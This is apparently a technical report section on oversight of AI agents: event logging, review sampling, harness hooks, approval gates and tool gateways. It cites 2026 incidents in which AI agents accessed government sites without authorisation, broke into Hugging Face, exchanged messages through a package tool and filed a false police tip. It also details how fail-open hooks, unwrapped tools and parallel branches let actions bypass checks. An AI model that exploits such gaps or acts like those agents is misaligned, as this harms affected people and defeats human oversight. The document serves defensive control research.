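Suppose a recorder can write 10,000 events a second and its buffer holds 20,000. A script starts thousands of small programs and produces 50,000 events a second for two seconds. The buffer gains 40,000 events a second and is full after half a second. Over the remaining 1.5 seconds, the recorder loses 60,000 of the 100,000 events the script produces. If the machine averages 100 events a second for the rest of the day, the day's loss is 0.7%, but a randomly chosen event from the script has a 40% chance of reaching the log.

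As with voluntary reports, the omissions are not random, so an average loss rate is a poor guide to how many important events are missing. The formulas for random sampling do not apply either, because events near a lost one are more likely to be missing.

A system should make lost events visible in the log itself. The simplest way is to number every event at its source, before it enters the buffer. If event 65,001 directly follows event 5,000, then 60,000 events are missing. A recorder that numbers events only when it writes them produces an unbroken series no matter how many it has lost. Numbering does not reveal losses at the end of a log, since no later event exposes the gap. To detect those, the source can regularly send a message, called a heartbeat, that contains the number of events so far. If the heartbeats stop, the operator knows that the silence may be due to a broken recorder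 rather than an idle agent.

The log also needs to record when each gap started and ended, so that anyone who finds nothing in that period can tell that the search was incomplete. The operator can test the whole arrangement by generating a known number of harmless events under heavy load and counting how many arrive.

Operators also have to decide what happens to the agent when the recorder falls behind. The Linux audit system, for instance, counts lost records, and an administrator can set it to ignore a loss, print a warning or halt the machine. Letting the agent continue without a record is called failing open, and stopping it is called failing closed. A middle option is to make programs wait until the buffer has room, which slows them down but prevents lost records as long as the recorder is still working.

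### Reading the full log later

Reviewers can search a stored log for any event it recorded, and search it again when they learn of a new kind of misconduct. However, the review may happen long after the action. Two cases that came to light in autumn 2026 are dated precisely enough to measure this delay.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. One was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's statement, places the discovery in mid-August. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the exact dates.

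In the other case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a public website, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Anthropic included the case among the unintended actions it described in a report of 9 October. The dates come from the Philadelphia police, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

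| | Medicare statistics portal | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Model acts | 18 June | 18 July |
| Company discovers the action | 11 August | 28 September |
| Company notifies the affected body | 10 September | 7 October |
| From action to discovery | 54 days | 72 days |
| From discovery to notification | 30 days | 9 days |

Better monitoring could have shortened the time from action to discovery, but not the 30 days OpenAI then took to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. That delay came from how the company handled what it knew.

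After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began a review of earlier activity and found the access. The delay therefore depended partly on when an unrelated incident prompted the company to look. With reviews on a fixed schedule, the interval between them at least limits how long a record can go unsearched.

Delays measured this way are probably too short, because they include only incidents already found. OpenAI is still working back through its records month by month, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. In that search, the company has since found another intrusion from June, into non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website. Any June incident the company has yet to find will have a longer delay than the Medicare case.

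People can also see evidence before they understand what it shows. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* describes how OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a tool meant for downloading software packages. The agents used the tool so heavily that it had an outage. A security investigation followed and OpenAI locked the tool down, but it did not yet understand the full scale of what the agents were doing. OpenAI has since conceded that early signs could have led to a faster response.

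Later review also requires that the records still exist. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the relevant ones before either discovery in the table. The EU AI Act generally requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for six months, which would have been long enough for both.

### What limits coverage

These searches cover very large amounts of data. OpenAI's review covers 50 petabytes and costs more than $500,000 a day, even with AI doing much of the searching, according to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. The same article attributes the delay in reporting the New South Wales intrusion to the amount of data. In another review, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

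These figures measure how much the companies searched. They do not give the companies' coverage, because they exclude any action that left no record.

Storage probably costs less than review. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 50 petabytes would cost about $1 million a month, while OpenAI reportedly spends over $15 million a month on the review. Storage can still be a serious obstacle for companies with smaller budgets. Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for a bank to keep every model call, reasoning step and tool call made by the agents that onboard its new clients. They add that the data is often scattered among several companies that do not share it.

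Reviewers' time is even more limited. If agents take 100,000 actions a day and each action takes two minutes to review, checking a 5% sample takes 167 hours, or a full day's work for about 21 people. Automatic detectors reduce the number of actions people must review but produce false alarms. Suppose ten of the 100,000 actions are violations, and a detector flags all ten along with 1% of the harmless actions. Reviewers then receive about 1,010 alarms, 99% of them false. Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and that 71% of staff in security operations centres suffer from burnout.

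Monitoring takes less compute when everything gets a light check and only a small share gets a thorough one. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which look for policy violations in what a model writes, now run the thorough analysis only on traffic that the light check flags. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, this cut the added compute from 23% to about 1%.

The saving depends on the light check, because the full analysis never receives the violations that the light check misses. If the light check flags 90% of violations and the full analysis recognises 95% of those, together they catch 85.5%. An operator can estimate how many violations the light check misses by also sending a random sample of unflagged actions for full analysis. If all 3,000 actions in such a sample are clean, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1%, at 95% confidence, on the rate of violations among unflagged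 actions.

Srikumar and Nguyen advise monitoring more heavily where the stakes are higher. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 actions taken each day are payments, and an operator can review 5,000 actions a day. Reviewing 5% of all actions gives a bad payment a 5% chance of review. Reviewing every payment and spending the other 3,000 reviews on the remaining 98,000 actions raises that chance to 100%, while the review rate for everything else falls only from 5% to about 3%. The operator must then weight the two groups when estimating the overall rate of bad actions, because payments are over-represented among the reviews.

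Both companies have responded to the 2026 incidents with measures besides extra searching. ITPro reports that OpenAI plans to put more computing power into monitoring its models' chains of thought, isolate its test environments and restrict their internet access. Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic has turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

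### Estimating a rate and stopping an act

Random sampling works best for estimating how common a behaviour is. If a reviewer finds 20 violations in 1,000 randomly chosen actions, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. The width of the interval depends on the number of actions reviewed and hardly at all on the total, so 1,000 reviews give nearly the same precision for 100 million actions as for 100,000. If the next version of the model produces 50 violations in 1,000 randomly chosen actions on the same work, the operator has strong evidence that the behaviour has become more common.

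A random sample can also be used to estimate the share of violations that the agent reports, which cannot be determined from a voluntary log alone. Suppose the agent had logged four of the 20 violations in the sample. Its estimated reporting rate would be about 20%. The 95% interval would be wide, from about 6% to 44%, because there are so few cases, but even at the upper end the agent would be leaving out most of its violations.

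Sampling and later review cannot reliably prevent a single act that nobody can undo. If an agent makes one large payment to the wrong account, a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing it. Reviewing every payment afterwards would reveal the mistake, but the money would already be gone. The operator could hold each sampled payment until a reviewer approves it, but that would stop the wrong one only 5% of the time. To stop it every time, the operator would have to check every payment before it goes through.

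## Checks built into the agent's own software

The harness is the easiest place to put a check that runs before every payment or message, because the model's tool calls already go through it. Programmers can write a wrapper, a function that runs the check and calls the real tool only if the check allows it. They can also register a hook, which the harness runs at a fixed point in its loop, such as just before a tool call. Either way, the model cannot skip the check on a covered call, but programmers decide which calls are covered.

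### One call, from proposal to record

Suppose the company with the coding agent writes a hook to enforce its rule about the one approved address. A call to the HTTP tool then goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes the call by returning the tool's name, the address and the text of the report. Nothing has left the machine yet.
2. The harness compares the tool's name with the patterns that programmers have registered. If no pattern matches, it goes straight to running the tool.
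3. If a pattern matches, the harness starts the hook's script, passes it the proposed call and waits. The script compares the address with the approved one and returns a verdict.
4. If the verdict is to allow the call, the harness runs the tool. Otherwise it gives the model the reason for the block, and the model can propose something else.
5. The harness records the outcome. It may also run a second hook here, which can log or review the result but cannot undo the transmission.

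If a programmer misspells the pattern, the hook's log looks the same as it would if the agent had never used the tool.

The wait in step 3 is also essential. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, accepts hooks that run in the background, and *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) suggests using them for an audit trail. The harness does not wait for these hooks, so they can record a transmission but cannot stop it.

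Even a hook that runs in time checks only a description of the action, and the thing described may change before the tool runs. Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* with a file path that led to a permitted file during the check and to a private one when the tool opened it. They list such stale approvals among the weaknesses they found. The remedy is to check the file again when the tool opens it.

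### Hooks in Claude Code and Codex CLI

According to Anthropic, the main hook event in Claude Code, its coding agent, fires after the model has written a tool call's arguments and before the harness processes the call. Other events fire at other points, such as the end of the agent's turn. A matcher can limit a hook to one tool, such as the shell. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can be a shell command, a web address, a prompt to a language model, a subagent or a call to a tool over MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools). The same events fire in the terminal, in code editors and in the desktop app, so developers keep the check when they switch between them.

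A script reports its verdict partly through its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and 1 means failure. Crosley, who checked Anthropic's documentation in July 2026, warns in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that only exit code 2 blocks a call in Claude Code, so a script that fails with the conventional code 1 lets the call proceed. Anthropic notes that when a script ends normally without output, the call is not automatically approved and still goes through the ordinary permission rules.

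Codex hooks became generally available in mid-May 2026 and covered ten events after three further releases that month (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Hooks After GA*). They also fail open. *Codex CLI Hooks* (Vaughan, 2026) reported in April that if a hook crashes, times out or returns output that Codex cannot parse, Codex marks the hook as failed and carries on with the operation. If the company's script asks a remote server for each verdict and the server is down for 15 minutes, every call during that time would go through unchecked. The script's author can reduce this risk by making the script block the call when it catches an error or reaches a time limit shorter than the harness's, but this does not help if the harness fails to start the script at all.

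In Claude Code, a user can disable all ordinary hooks with one setting, but not managed hooks, which an administrator installs. According to *Claude Code Hooks*, an unofficial guide, administrators can also block all hooks except managed ones, and Claude Code takes a snapshot of its hooks at the start of a session, so later edits don't take effect immediately.

*Codex中文官方文档*, a Chinese copy of OpenAI's documentation, advises administrators to also lock the hooks feature to "on" if they want managed hooks to run even when a user has switched hooks off. OpenAI states that Codex loads all matching hooks from the various settings files, so a project's own file adds to the company's hooks without replacing them.

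Codex prompts users to review any hook that did not come from an administrator, and prompts them again if the hook's contents change. This protects users from unfamiliar code in a downloaded project. But a hook awaiting review does not run, so even a harmless edit to a safety check can disable it until somebody approves the new version.

### Unwrapped tools and unequal checks

According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Hooks Graduate to Stable*, Codex's file-editing tool did not trigger the hook events before or after a call until version 0.124, released in April 2026. Before then, a company could have written a correct hook to protect certain files, seen no errors, and still had no check on edits made with that tool. Frameworks for building agents leave even more to the programmer. Lazer and colleagues point out that a framework's support for approvals or tool restrictions enforces nothing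 until an application configures it.

A more common defect is that two tools can produce the same effect but have different checks. Anthropic gives an example of a hook that protects sensitive files, such as those that store passwords, with a script that compares the file path in a proposed call with a list and blocks the call if it finds a match. This works for an editing tool, whose calls have a separate field for the path. In a shell command that writes to the same file, the path is somewhere inside a line of text. The shell therefore needs another check, and it is hard to write one that recognises every way a command can change a file.

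OpenAI warns in its documentation that a script the model writes may do what a hook would have blocked, as *PermissionRequest Hooks as a Programmatic Policy Engine* (Vaughan, 2026) reports. Vaughan recommends combining hooks with a sandbox, which Codex provides through the operating system.

*Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a harness meant to apply the same checks to actions that have the same effects. Its built-in tools, plugins and MCP tools all go through one registry and one permission gate. Yu tested one permitted and one forbidden change for each of five routes: the built-in write tool, the shell, an alias for a tool, an MCP tool and an MCP tool loaded by a plugin. The gate returned the correct verdict in all ten cases. Yu called only the function that returns the verdict and never carried out the changes, so the test does not show that the harness enforces the verdict on every route. The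 gate also relies on each tool's description of its own side effects, which may be wrong.

An agent can start subagents to handle parts of a task, and these can reopen the same gap if they do not inherit the checks. In Metis, a subagent gets a copy of the gate and a reduced list of tools. With both in place, the harness blocked a forbidden action and hid all five tools the subagent was not supposed to have. When Yu removed both, the action went through and the subagent could see all five tools. Yu tested only one case per condition, and because the gate and the reduced list were removed together, the test cannot show how much each contributed.

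### Approvals that pause only part of a run

A wrapped tool may still act at the wrong time. Agents often do several things at once, because either the model proposes several calls in one turn or the programmer built a workflow with parallel branches. If one branch pauses for a person's approval, the others may keep going.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026, tested what the stopping features of six widely used frameworks guarantee. Khan defined four guarantees that an operator might expect:

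- Approval: no action that needs approval takes effect between the pause and the decision.
- Rejection: a rejected action never takes effect.
- Resumption: each action takes effect at most once, even if the framework repeats a step when the run resumes.
- Cancellation or timeout: nothing further takes effect after the caller learns that the run has stopped.

None of the frameworks formally guarantees all this. Khan infers the guarantees from the features' names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow stops. A framework that fails a test may therefore be working as its programmers intended.

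The tests, which Khan calls probes, are small programs that use ordinary functions in place of a language model. The result therefore depends only on how the framework schedules its work, and anyone can repeat the test without access to a model. The probe for the approval guarantee sets up two branches in the same step, one that asks for approval and one that performs an action. The action adds an entry to a log at the point where a real tool would send an email or take a payment. Khan decided in advance that the framework would fail the test if the entry appeared while the run was still waiting for approval.

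Five of the six implementations have an approval gate before the action, and all five failed the approval test. Khan calls this failure a sibling leak. One of the five is a JavaScript version of another, so only four of the designs are independent. The sixth, CrewAI, requests human feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no gate to test.

| Framework | Parallel action during approval pause | Action repeated on resumption | Action after cancellation | Action after timeout |
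|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No gate | Not tested | Yes | Caller waits past the deadline and the action takes effect |

Failing the approval test also means failing the rejection test, because a person cannot reject an action that has already happened. Khan confirmed this with a real web request, which reached its destination about half a second before the scripted rejection. A faster reviewer would not have helped, because the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver a decision.

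The other failures have different causes. LangGraph restarts a paused step from the beginning, so a step that takes a payment before asking for approval takes it again when the step resumes. Its documentation warns about the restart. The three frameworks that passed this test save completed work and do not redo it.

Whether cancellation works depends on programming details that an operator would rarely see. In the Python frameworks, the failures in the table involved tools that ran in a separate thread and kept going after the caller had cancelled the run. Khan also tested a tool written to cooperate with cancellation in three of these frameworks, and it stopped cleanly in all three. OpenAI's framework avoids one timeout problem by not allowing a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt.

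### Where the leak starts and stops

To test whether the sibling leak occurred only in the hand-written probes, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. Each was a tree of three to eight steps with one approval gate and one to three actions. LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds. All the branches that are ready run together, and the framework pauses for approval only after the round ends. Consistent with this schedule, all 577 actions in the same round as the gate took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the gate.

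This makes the defect predictable, and programmers can avoid it by having the workflow start the transmission only after the approval step has finished. If the workflow places the transmission beside the approval step, the message can go out without waiting for approval. The two diagrams can look almost alike, and a test that only approves requests would not distinguish them, since the message goes out in both cases. The 1,000 workflows establish this rule only for LangGraph. For the other frameworks, the evidence comes from single probes and a smaller number of live runs.

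Switching to more robust workflow software does not necessarily help. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine built to recover long-running processes after a crash. It did not repeat completed work, but a parallel action still took effect while another branch waited for approval. Temporal's documentation does not suggest that it would prevent this, and a team that adopted Temporal for its reliability would still have to arrange for parallel actions to wait.

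### How often models trigger it

The probes show that the leak can happen but not how often it does. When the model plans the calls, a leak requires it to propose both an action that needs approval and another call in the same turn. Khan ran ten tasks 100 times each per model to measure how often this happens. GPT-4o proposed such a combination in 14% of runs, Llama 3.3 in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%. DeepSeek V4-flash never did so in 975 usable runs. Rates varied even more between tasks. On a task that involved looking something up and then cleaning up, the rate was 75% for GPT-4o and 90% for Llama.

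Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause a leak. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%.

| Model | Runs | Action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 300 | 0 |

Whenever a model proposed the risky combination, the action leaked. This was almost inevitable because Khan's workflow put the approval request and the action on parallel branches. The 18% is therefore the rate at which these models proposed the combination on tasks chosen to elicit it. Nobody has counted how often companies build workflows with this defect.

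The models behaved more cautiously on tasks that Khan did not write. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, GPT-4o and Claude usually looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that contained a change needing approval also contained a harmless lookup. If the turns are treated as independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% on the true rate. GPT-4o proposed two or more changes together in nine of its 52 turns that contained a change needing approval, and Claude never did.

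The task seems to matter as much as the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it proposed both in the same turn in all 500 runs. In τ-bench, the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks require at least two changes. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on a model to make changes one at a time, since a different task or a new model version could alter that behavior.

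Public bug reports provide weaker evidence. Khan found 13 reports of related failures in the issue trackers of three projects, including tasks that repeated work after resuming and tasks that continued after cancellation. None described an action taking effect while a person was deciding on it. Users may not notice when this happens, or it may be rare.

Khan, an independent researcher, is the study's only author. He wrote the exposure tasks and designed the proposed remedy. More than half of the live leaks came from GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and framework updates may already have changed some results. The scheduling results are more dependable than the frequencies because they come from deterministic tests on named software versions, and the code for repeating them is available.

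### SoundGate's rules for admitting an action

The remedy is a separate program called SoundGate. Programmers wrap each tool so that it must ask SoundGate for permission immediately before acting. The wrapper submits the identity of the run, a key that names the action, and a flag that indicates whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
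2. If SoundGate has already released an action with this key in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

When a person approves a held action, SoundGate releases it unless someone has cancelled the run in the meantime. A rejection is permanent, and a cancellation discards all of the run's held actions. The rules apply in order, so if a thread left over from a cancelled run tries to send a message that needs no approval, rule 1 blocks it before rule 5 can release it.

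Rule 4 prevents the sibling leak by holding individual actions rather than pausing the whole run. In Khan's test of the parallel case, SoundGate held both actions and refused both after the rejection. This works only if the programmers have marked both actions as needing approval. If they mark the parallel action as harmless, rule 5 releases it during the pause.

Rule 2 depends on the choice of key. A repeated attempt at the same payment must have the same key as the first, for example one based on the order number. If a wrapper generates a new key each time, SoundGate treats the repeat as a new action, and rule 5 will release it again unless it needs approval, so the customer may pay twice. Khan acknowledges that this removes the protection against repeats, but he also writes that mistakes with keys never cause silent double releases. The second claim is true only when both submissions have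 the same key. If a wrapper instead uses one key for two different payments, SoundGate refuses the second, an inconvenience that somebody will notice.

Unlike the hooks in Codex, the arrangement fails closed, meaning that the wrapper does not act if it cannot reach SoundGate. Khan checked this by leaving SoundGate off and by killing it during a run. An action also stays blocked indefinitely if the reviewer is absent, but an operator can add a timer that rejects anything held too long.

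With SoundGate in place, the number of leaks in the live runs fell from 215 to zero in 1,200. Khan also ran 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval to see whether SoundGate interfered with legitimate work. It released all 20 changes the agent submitted and typically added about a millisecond to each.

### The condition behind the proof

Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only three options when one of them pauses for approval. It can make the other branches' actions wait, which gives up some of the parallelism. It can let them proceed, which is the leak. Or it can send each action through an admission check that takes account of the pending decision and does not depend on the framework's schedule. SoundGate runs such a check from outside the framework, but a framework could also build one in. Metis comes close to the first option by settling every pending approval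 in a batch of calls before any of them starts. This is somewhat slower, since a harmless lookup has to wait for a person's answer about an unrelated payment.

The safety proof for SoundGate shows that all four guarantees hold if every action with an outside effect waits for a release. Khan used proof-checking software to verify the guarantees for a mathematical model of the rules, with any number of runs and keys. He then compared the model with the actual program over 12 million random operations and found no difference. Testing and model checking exposed two errors in earlier versions, one of which could release a held action twice.

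No proof covers the first half, which is equivalent to complete mediation. An unwrapped tool never submits its calls, so the rules can't check them. The Python wrapper is only 22 lines long, and Khan considers the hard part to be finding every tool in a large codebase that needs it. He offers a code scanner to help find these tools, and operating-system restrictions to block network access for any left unwrapped.

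### Instrumenting many frameworks at once

Developers can reduce the wrapping work by putting the check in a library that many agents share. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) modifies the libraries that programs use to communicate with language models. Adding two lines of code starts Aegis, which supports 14 agent frameworks. When a model's response contains a tool call, Aegis suspends the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server. The server extracts all the text from the arguments, checks it against 22 patterns associated with attacks and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person.

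Yuan and colleagues say that the whole agent stops and no tools run while a person decides. If this also holds for parallel branches, Aegis avoids the sibling leak, although Khan did not test it. Because Aegis intercepts the model's response, it also covers tools added later, as long as the model calls them through one of the modified libraries.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, all of them database queries that resembled attacks. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The attacks used known techniques that its patterns were designed to recognise, so the result is weak evidence of how Aegis would handle new ones. The paper's threat model also excludes calls made outside the modified libraries. In the example of the coding agent, Aegis would check the text of the shell command that starts a script, but not the data the script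 transmits.

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to cover both agents that act through tools and agents that operate an app's buttons and menus. It converts each proposed action into a common record of who is acting, on what, through which channel and with what content. A single check evaluates the record before the action takes effect.

The check can also use information recorded earlier in the session. Suppose one agent reads payroll data, another puts the figures into a budget report, and a third sends the report to a customer. Each step looks normal on its own, and the third agent may not know where the figures came from. OpenAgentFlow records sensitive values when they first appear and looks for them in later actions. It gets this information from its own observation points rather than from an agent's account of where the data came from.

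On 1,220 test cases from a public benchmark, OpenAgentFlow recognised 96.6% of unsafe actions and interfered with 2.0% of safe ones. On 300 cases designed around its policies, it blocked 95.4% of attacks. These figures measure how well the check judges the actions it receives.

Chen and colleagues claim mandatory mediation only for "instrumented" actions, those for which programmers have added an interception point. They acknowledge that other actions bypass the check, and each new channel needs its own interception point. Within that scope, coverage is 1 by definition, as it would be for a rule that applied only to calls to the HTTP tool.

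To estimate the share of unsafe actions the system would stop, an operator must multiply its accuracy by its coverage of the original rule. If the check received 85% of the coding agent's transmissions, as in the earlier example, and detected 96.6% of the unsafe ones among them, it would stop about 82% of all unsafe transmissions, assuming these are no more common on the unchecked routes. Detecting every unsafe transmission it received would raise the figure only to 85%, whereas covering the shell and the script as well would raise it to 96.6%.

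## Gateways between the agent and its tools

A gateway is a separate process between the agent and its tools or the network. It forwards or refuses each request it receives and writes its own record. SoundGate also runs separately, but it only returns a verdict, which the wrapper in the harness must enforce. A gateway forwards requests itself, so a request it refuses is not delivered even if the harness ignores the refusal. Whether the gateway receives every request depends on how the operator has set up the network and the credentials.

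### One call through an MCP proxy

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program called a tool server offers one or more tools. The harness connects to the server and receives each tool's name, description and parameters. When the model calls a tool, the harness sends the call to the server, which runs the tool. Microsoft points out that the protocol has no built-in point for checking whether a particular agent may make a particular call.

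A proxy can supply that point. To the harness it looks like the tool server, and to the tool server it looks like the harness. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes one called the Agentic Reference Monitor. Suppose the company in the earlier example gives its coding agent an MCP tool for sending the status report. A call then goes through these steps:

1. The harness asks the proxy for its tools and receives the list that the real server would have sent.
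2. The model proposes sending the report to an address, and the harness passes the request to the proxy.
3. The proxy runs four groups of checks and stops at the first refusal. The first group applies fixed limits, such as refusing arguments of more than 10,000 characters or text that looks like a password. The second traces where the arguments came from. The third derives limits from the tool's own list of parameters. The fourth applies the operator's rules, including the one about the approved address.
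4. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the request, records the result and its origin, and returns the result to the agent.
5. If a check fails, the proxy returns an error and the tool server receives nothing.
6. In both cases the proxy logs the decision and the outcome of each group of checks.

By default, the second group blocks any call whose arguments depend on an untrusted source. For example, if the operator has marked bug reports from outsiders as untrusted, the proxy would block a status report that quotes one.

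A refusal can also reveal information. If the proxy stops the agent from reading a file, the agent may infer that the file exists and mention this in a later message that contains none of the file's text. Chinaei's proxy therefore treats the next call as suspect and blocks it. Read literally, the published algorithm would block that call whatever it was, and because that block is also a refusal, it would block the next one too. Chinaei acknowledges that the method can flag harmless calls but did not measure how often.

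The enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python, which is short enough to analyse completely, as Anderson required. The checks took less than a millisecond. In Chinaei's evaluation, the proxy blocked all three attacks, while a version with simpler tracing blocked none. However, Chinaei built each scenario around a feature that the simpler version lacked, and the evaluation did not use a live model.

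Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit also sits between the agent and its tools, and it inspects the tool servers' responses as well as the agent's calls. Microsoft reports that the toolkit added less than a millisecond per call in the company's own benchmark. Microsoft also tested an agent restricted only by written safety instructions, using 45 adversarial prompts and 15 ordinary ones, and found a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The toolkit checks each call separately and cannot yet detect a series of permitted calls that together break a rule.

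### No other path and no other key

A gateway achieves complete mediation if the agent has no other network path for producing the same effect and no credential, such as a password or access key, that the destination would accept without the gateway.

How much withholding credentials helps depends on the rule. The company's rule forbids sending to any address but one, and many of the forbidden servers accept messages from anyone, so the company has to close every network path that bypasses the gateway. If a rule covers only payments through one provider, the provider's login can enforce much of it. The gateway keeps the access key and attaches it to each approved request, and the provider rejects any payment request that the agent sends directly because it has no key.

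It is safer to deny the agent both a key and a network path, even when denying one looks sufficient. A forgotten firewall exception or a key left in a configuration file may do no harm alone, but together they give the agent a route around the gateway. The gateway should also keep its key under an account that the agent's tools cannot read. If developers used the key before the gateway existed, the company should replace it, because copies may survive in old files.

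An MCP proxy alone meets neither part of the condition. In the running example, the shell and the script reach the network without using MCP. A user might also connect the harness directly to another tool server, and the proxy would have no record of it. Microsoft lists such unregistered servers among the risks that its toolkit covers only partially.

Chinaei claims that the Agentic Reference Monitor achieves complete mediation because it is the only proxy between the agent and the tool server. In the threat model, Chinaei also assumes that the agent affects the outside world only through tool calls. Chinaei later concedes that complete mediation depends on the operator routing every call through the proxy, which the proxy's code cannot guarantee.

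### Agenra's verified core

A gateway can also misjudge the requests it does receive. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) reduces this risk with a decision-making component written in Lean, a language that lets programmers prove properties of their code and have a computer check the proofs.

The main example for Agenra is close to the one used here. An agent must send Alice the public fields of a private report, and may do so at most once. Agenra gives the agent references to stored values, so that the monitor can look up the actual content and its origin. The monitor allows the message only if the text came from the tool that removes private fields, the address came from a designated directory, and the agent has a permitted send left. It deducts the send before running the mail tool and does not restore it if the tool fails, since the message may have been sent anyway.

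An application can also require a person's approval for a particular call. The approval works once and covers only the exact content and recipient, so an edited message needs a new approval.

The proofs establish, among other things, that no permission exceeds its limit. They do not cover the Python code that translates the policy, passes calls to the Lean core and runs the tools. The guarantees therefore assume that this code runs exactly the call the core checked and that nobody can modify or bypass the code. Shivakumar and colleagues state these assumptions and add that the barrier between the agent and the monitor does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so an operator who lets an agent run its own scripts needs another barrier.

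Agenra also addresses policy changes that unintentionally break existing workflows. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete file B once, and a second lets it delete file A once. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. The monitor uses the first permission that fits, so if the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. The agent can also now delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test a checker for this problem. The checker certified all 21 changes that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. Certification does not mean that a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two breaks no workflow but lets the agent send a message that the old policy would have blocked.

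The proofs also cannot supply a rule that the policy's author left out. In trials with live models, an early version of the policy did not require the message text to come from the tool that removes private fields. When the researchers replayed the recorded calls, that version admitted five calls that the corrected policy rejects.

The same trials tested planted instructions to send the raw report. Without a guard, the model Qwen sent it in 15 of 20 runs and Hermes in one of 20. With Agenra, neither model sent it, but a guard the researchers wrote by hand performed just as well. The trials therefore support checking each send but do not show a benefit from the proofs, which are valuable in cases nobody thought to test. The delay was small, with workflows of three to five calls taking a median of 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds with the Lean core and 0.76 to 1.52 with an equivalent Python monitor,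 including the time the tools took.

### ZeroGate's single-use passes

An approval given in advance may no longer fit the request by the time the agent sends it. Lazer and colleagues found this weakness in checks on file paths. Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, ties each approval to one exact request:

1. Once the final request is known, an approval service reviews it and signs a pass. The pass contains a fingerprint of the request, an expiry time and a number that is valid once. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the request, and in practice any change to the request produces a different code.
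2. Just before dispatch, a trusted program computes the fingerprint again from the data about to leave.
3. The gate checks the signature, the fingerprint, the expiry time and its own copy of the current policy version.
4. In one database transaction, the gate marks the number as used, deducts from any budget and writes a receipt. Only then may the request leave.

If someone swaps the file after approval, the fingerprints differ and the gate refuses. When eight processes presented the same pass at once in one of Wang's tests, the gate admitted only one. This protection against reuse depends on a single database, so two regional gates with separate databases could each accept a copy of the same pass.

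Wang measured the delay over 4,800 writes to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage. In half, the program requested approval when the write was ready to send, and in the other half it had obtained approval earlier. The final check in the table runs from handing over the request to receiving permission, and 95% of requests completed it within the time listed.

| Simultaneous workers | Final check, approval on demand | Final check, approval in advance | Mean total time, on demand | Mean total time, in advance |
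|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 ms | 11 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45 ms | 10 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334 ms | 10 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Advance approval shortened the last step but made the whole process much longer, mostly because the prepared requests waited in batches. It would suit a scheduled upload, where the file is ready and has to wait anyway, but not an agent whose next message depends on the reply to its last one.

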